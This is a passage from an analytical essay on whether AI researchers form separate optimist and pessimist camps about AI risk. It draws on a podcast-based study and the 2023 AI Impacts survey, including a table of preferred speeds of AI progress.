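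The middle is nearly empty partly because of how the data were collected and labeled. Podcast hosts invite people with something definite to argue, and sorting each conclusion under one of three labels discards any difference of degree. Two people who both put the risk at 10% could be counted on opposite sides if one concluded that we should worry and the other that things will probably be fine. Koçak and colleagues also counted conclusions rather than people. When they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, they had to discard 40 pairs because both conclusions came from the same speaker.

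The results look different when a survey asks for probabilities. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues call respondents net optimists if they gave good outcomes a higher total probability than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. Among net pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely good" outcomes.

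Net optimists were 68% of the sample, and optimists who saw at least a 5% chance of disaster were about 33% of all respondents. Overall, 58% of respondents saw a chance that high, so more than half of the researchers who take the danger seriously by this measure are optimists on balance. The overlap is more notable because each person's probabilities for the five outcomes had to add up to 100%, so every point given to a good outcome left less for the bad ones.

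Outlook and risk estimates are still related. The same figures imply that about 79% of respondents who weren't net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of the optimists. But if researchers were split between a camp that dismisses catastrophe and one that expects it, far fewer optimists would have given it a chance that high.

This evidence is limited too, because 5% is a low bar and some people may write it to say "almost certainly not" politely. All these figures are also compatible with separate camps centred on, for example, 5% and 40%. Since nearly everyone answered this question, analysts can look for such camps directly. Grace and colleagues displayed 800 of the respondents from most to least optimistic, sorted by a weighted sum of their five probabilities. A histogram of that sum for all 2,704 people who answered would show whether there is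 a dip in the middle.

Another question in the survey touches on the dispute between people who want to accelerate AI and people who want to slow it down. Grace and colleagues asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
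| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The answers form one broad hump, with no dip at the current speed. Two camps less than 2 standard deviations apart could produce the same shape, and so could more distant camps if the answers contain enough random error. A survey that offered only "faster" and "slower" would have forced the 27% in the middle to choose a side, and its results would have looked like two camps of similar size.
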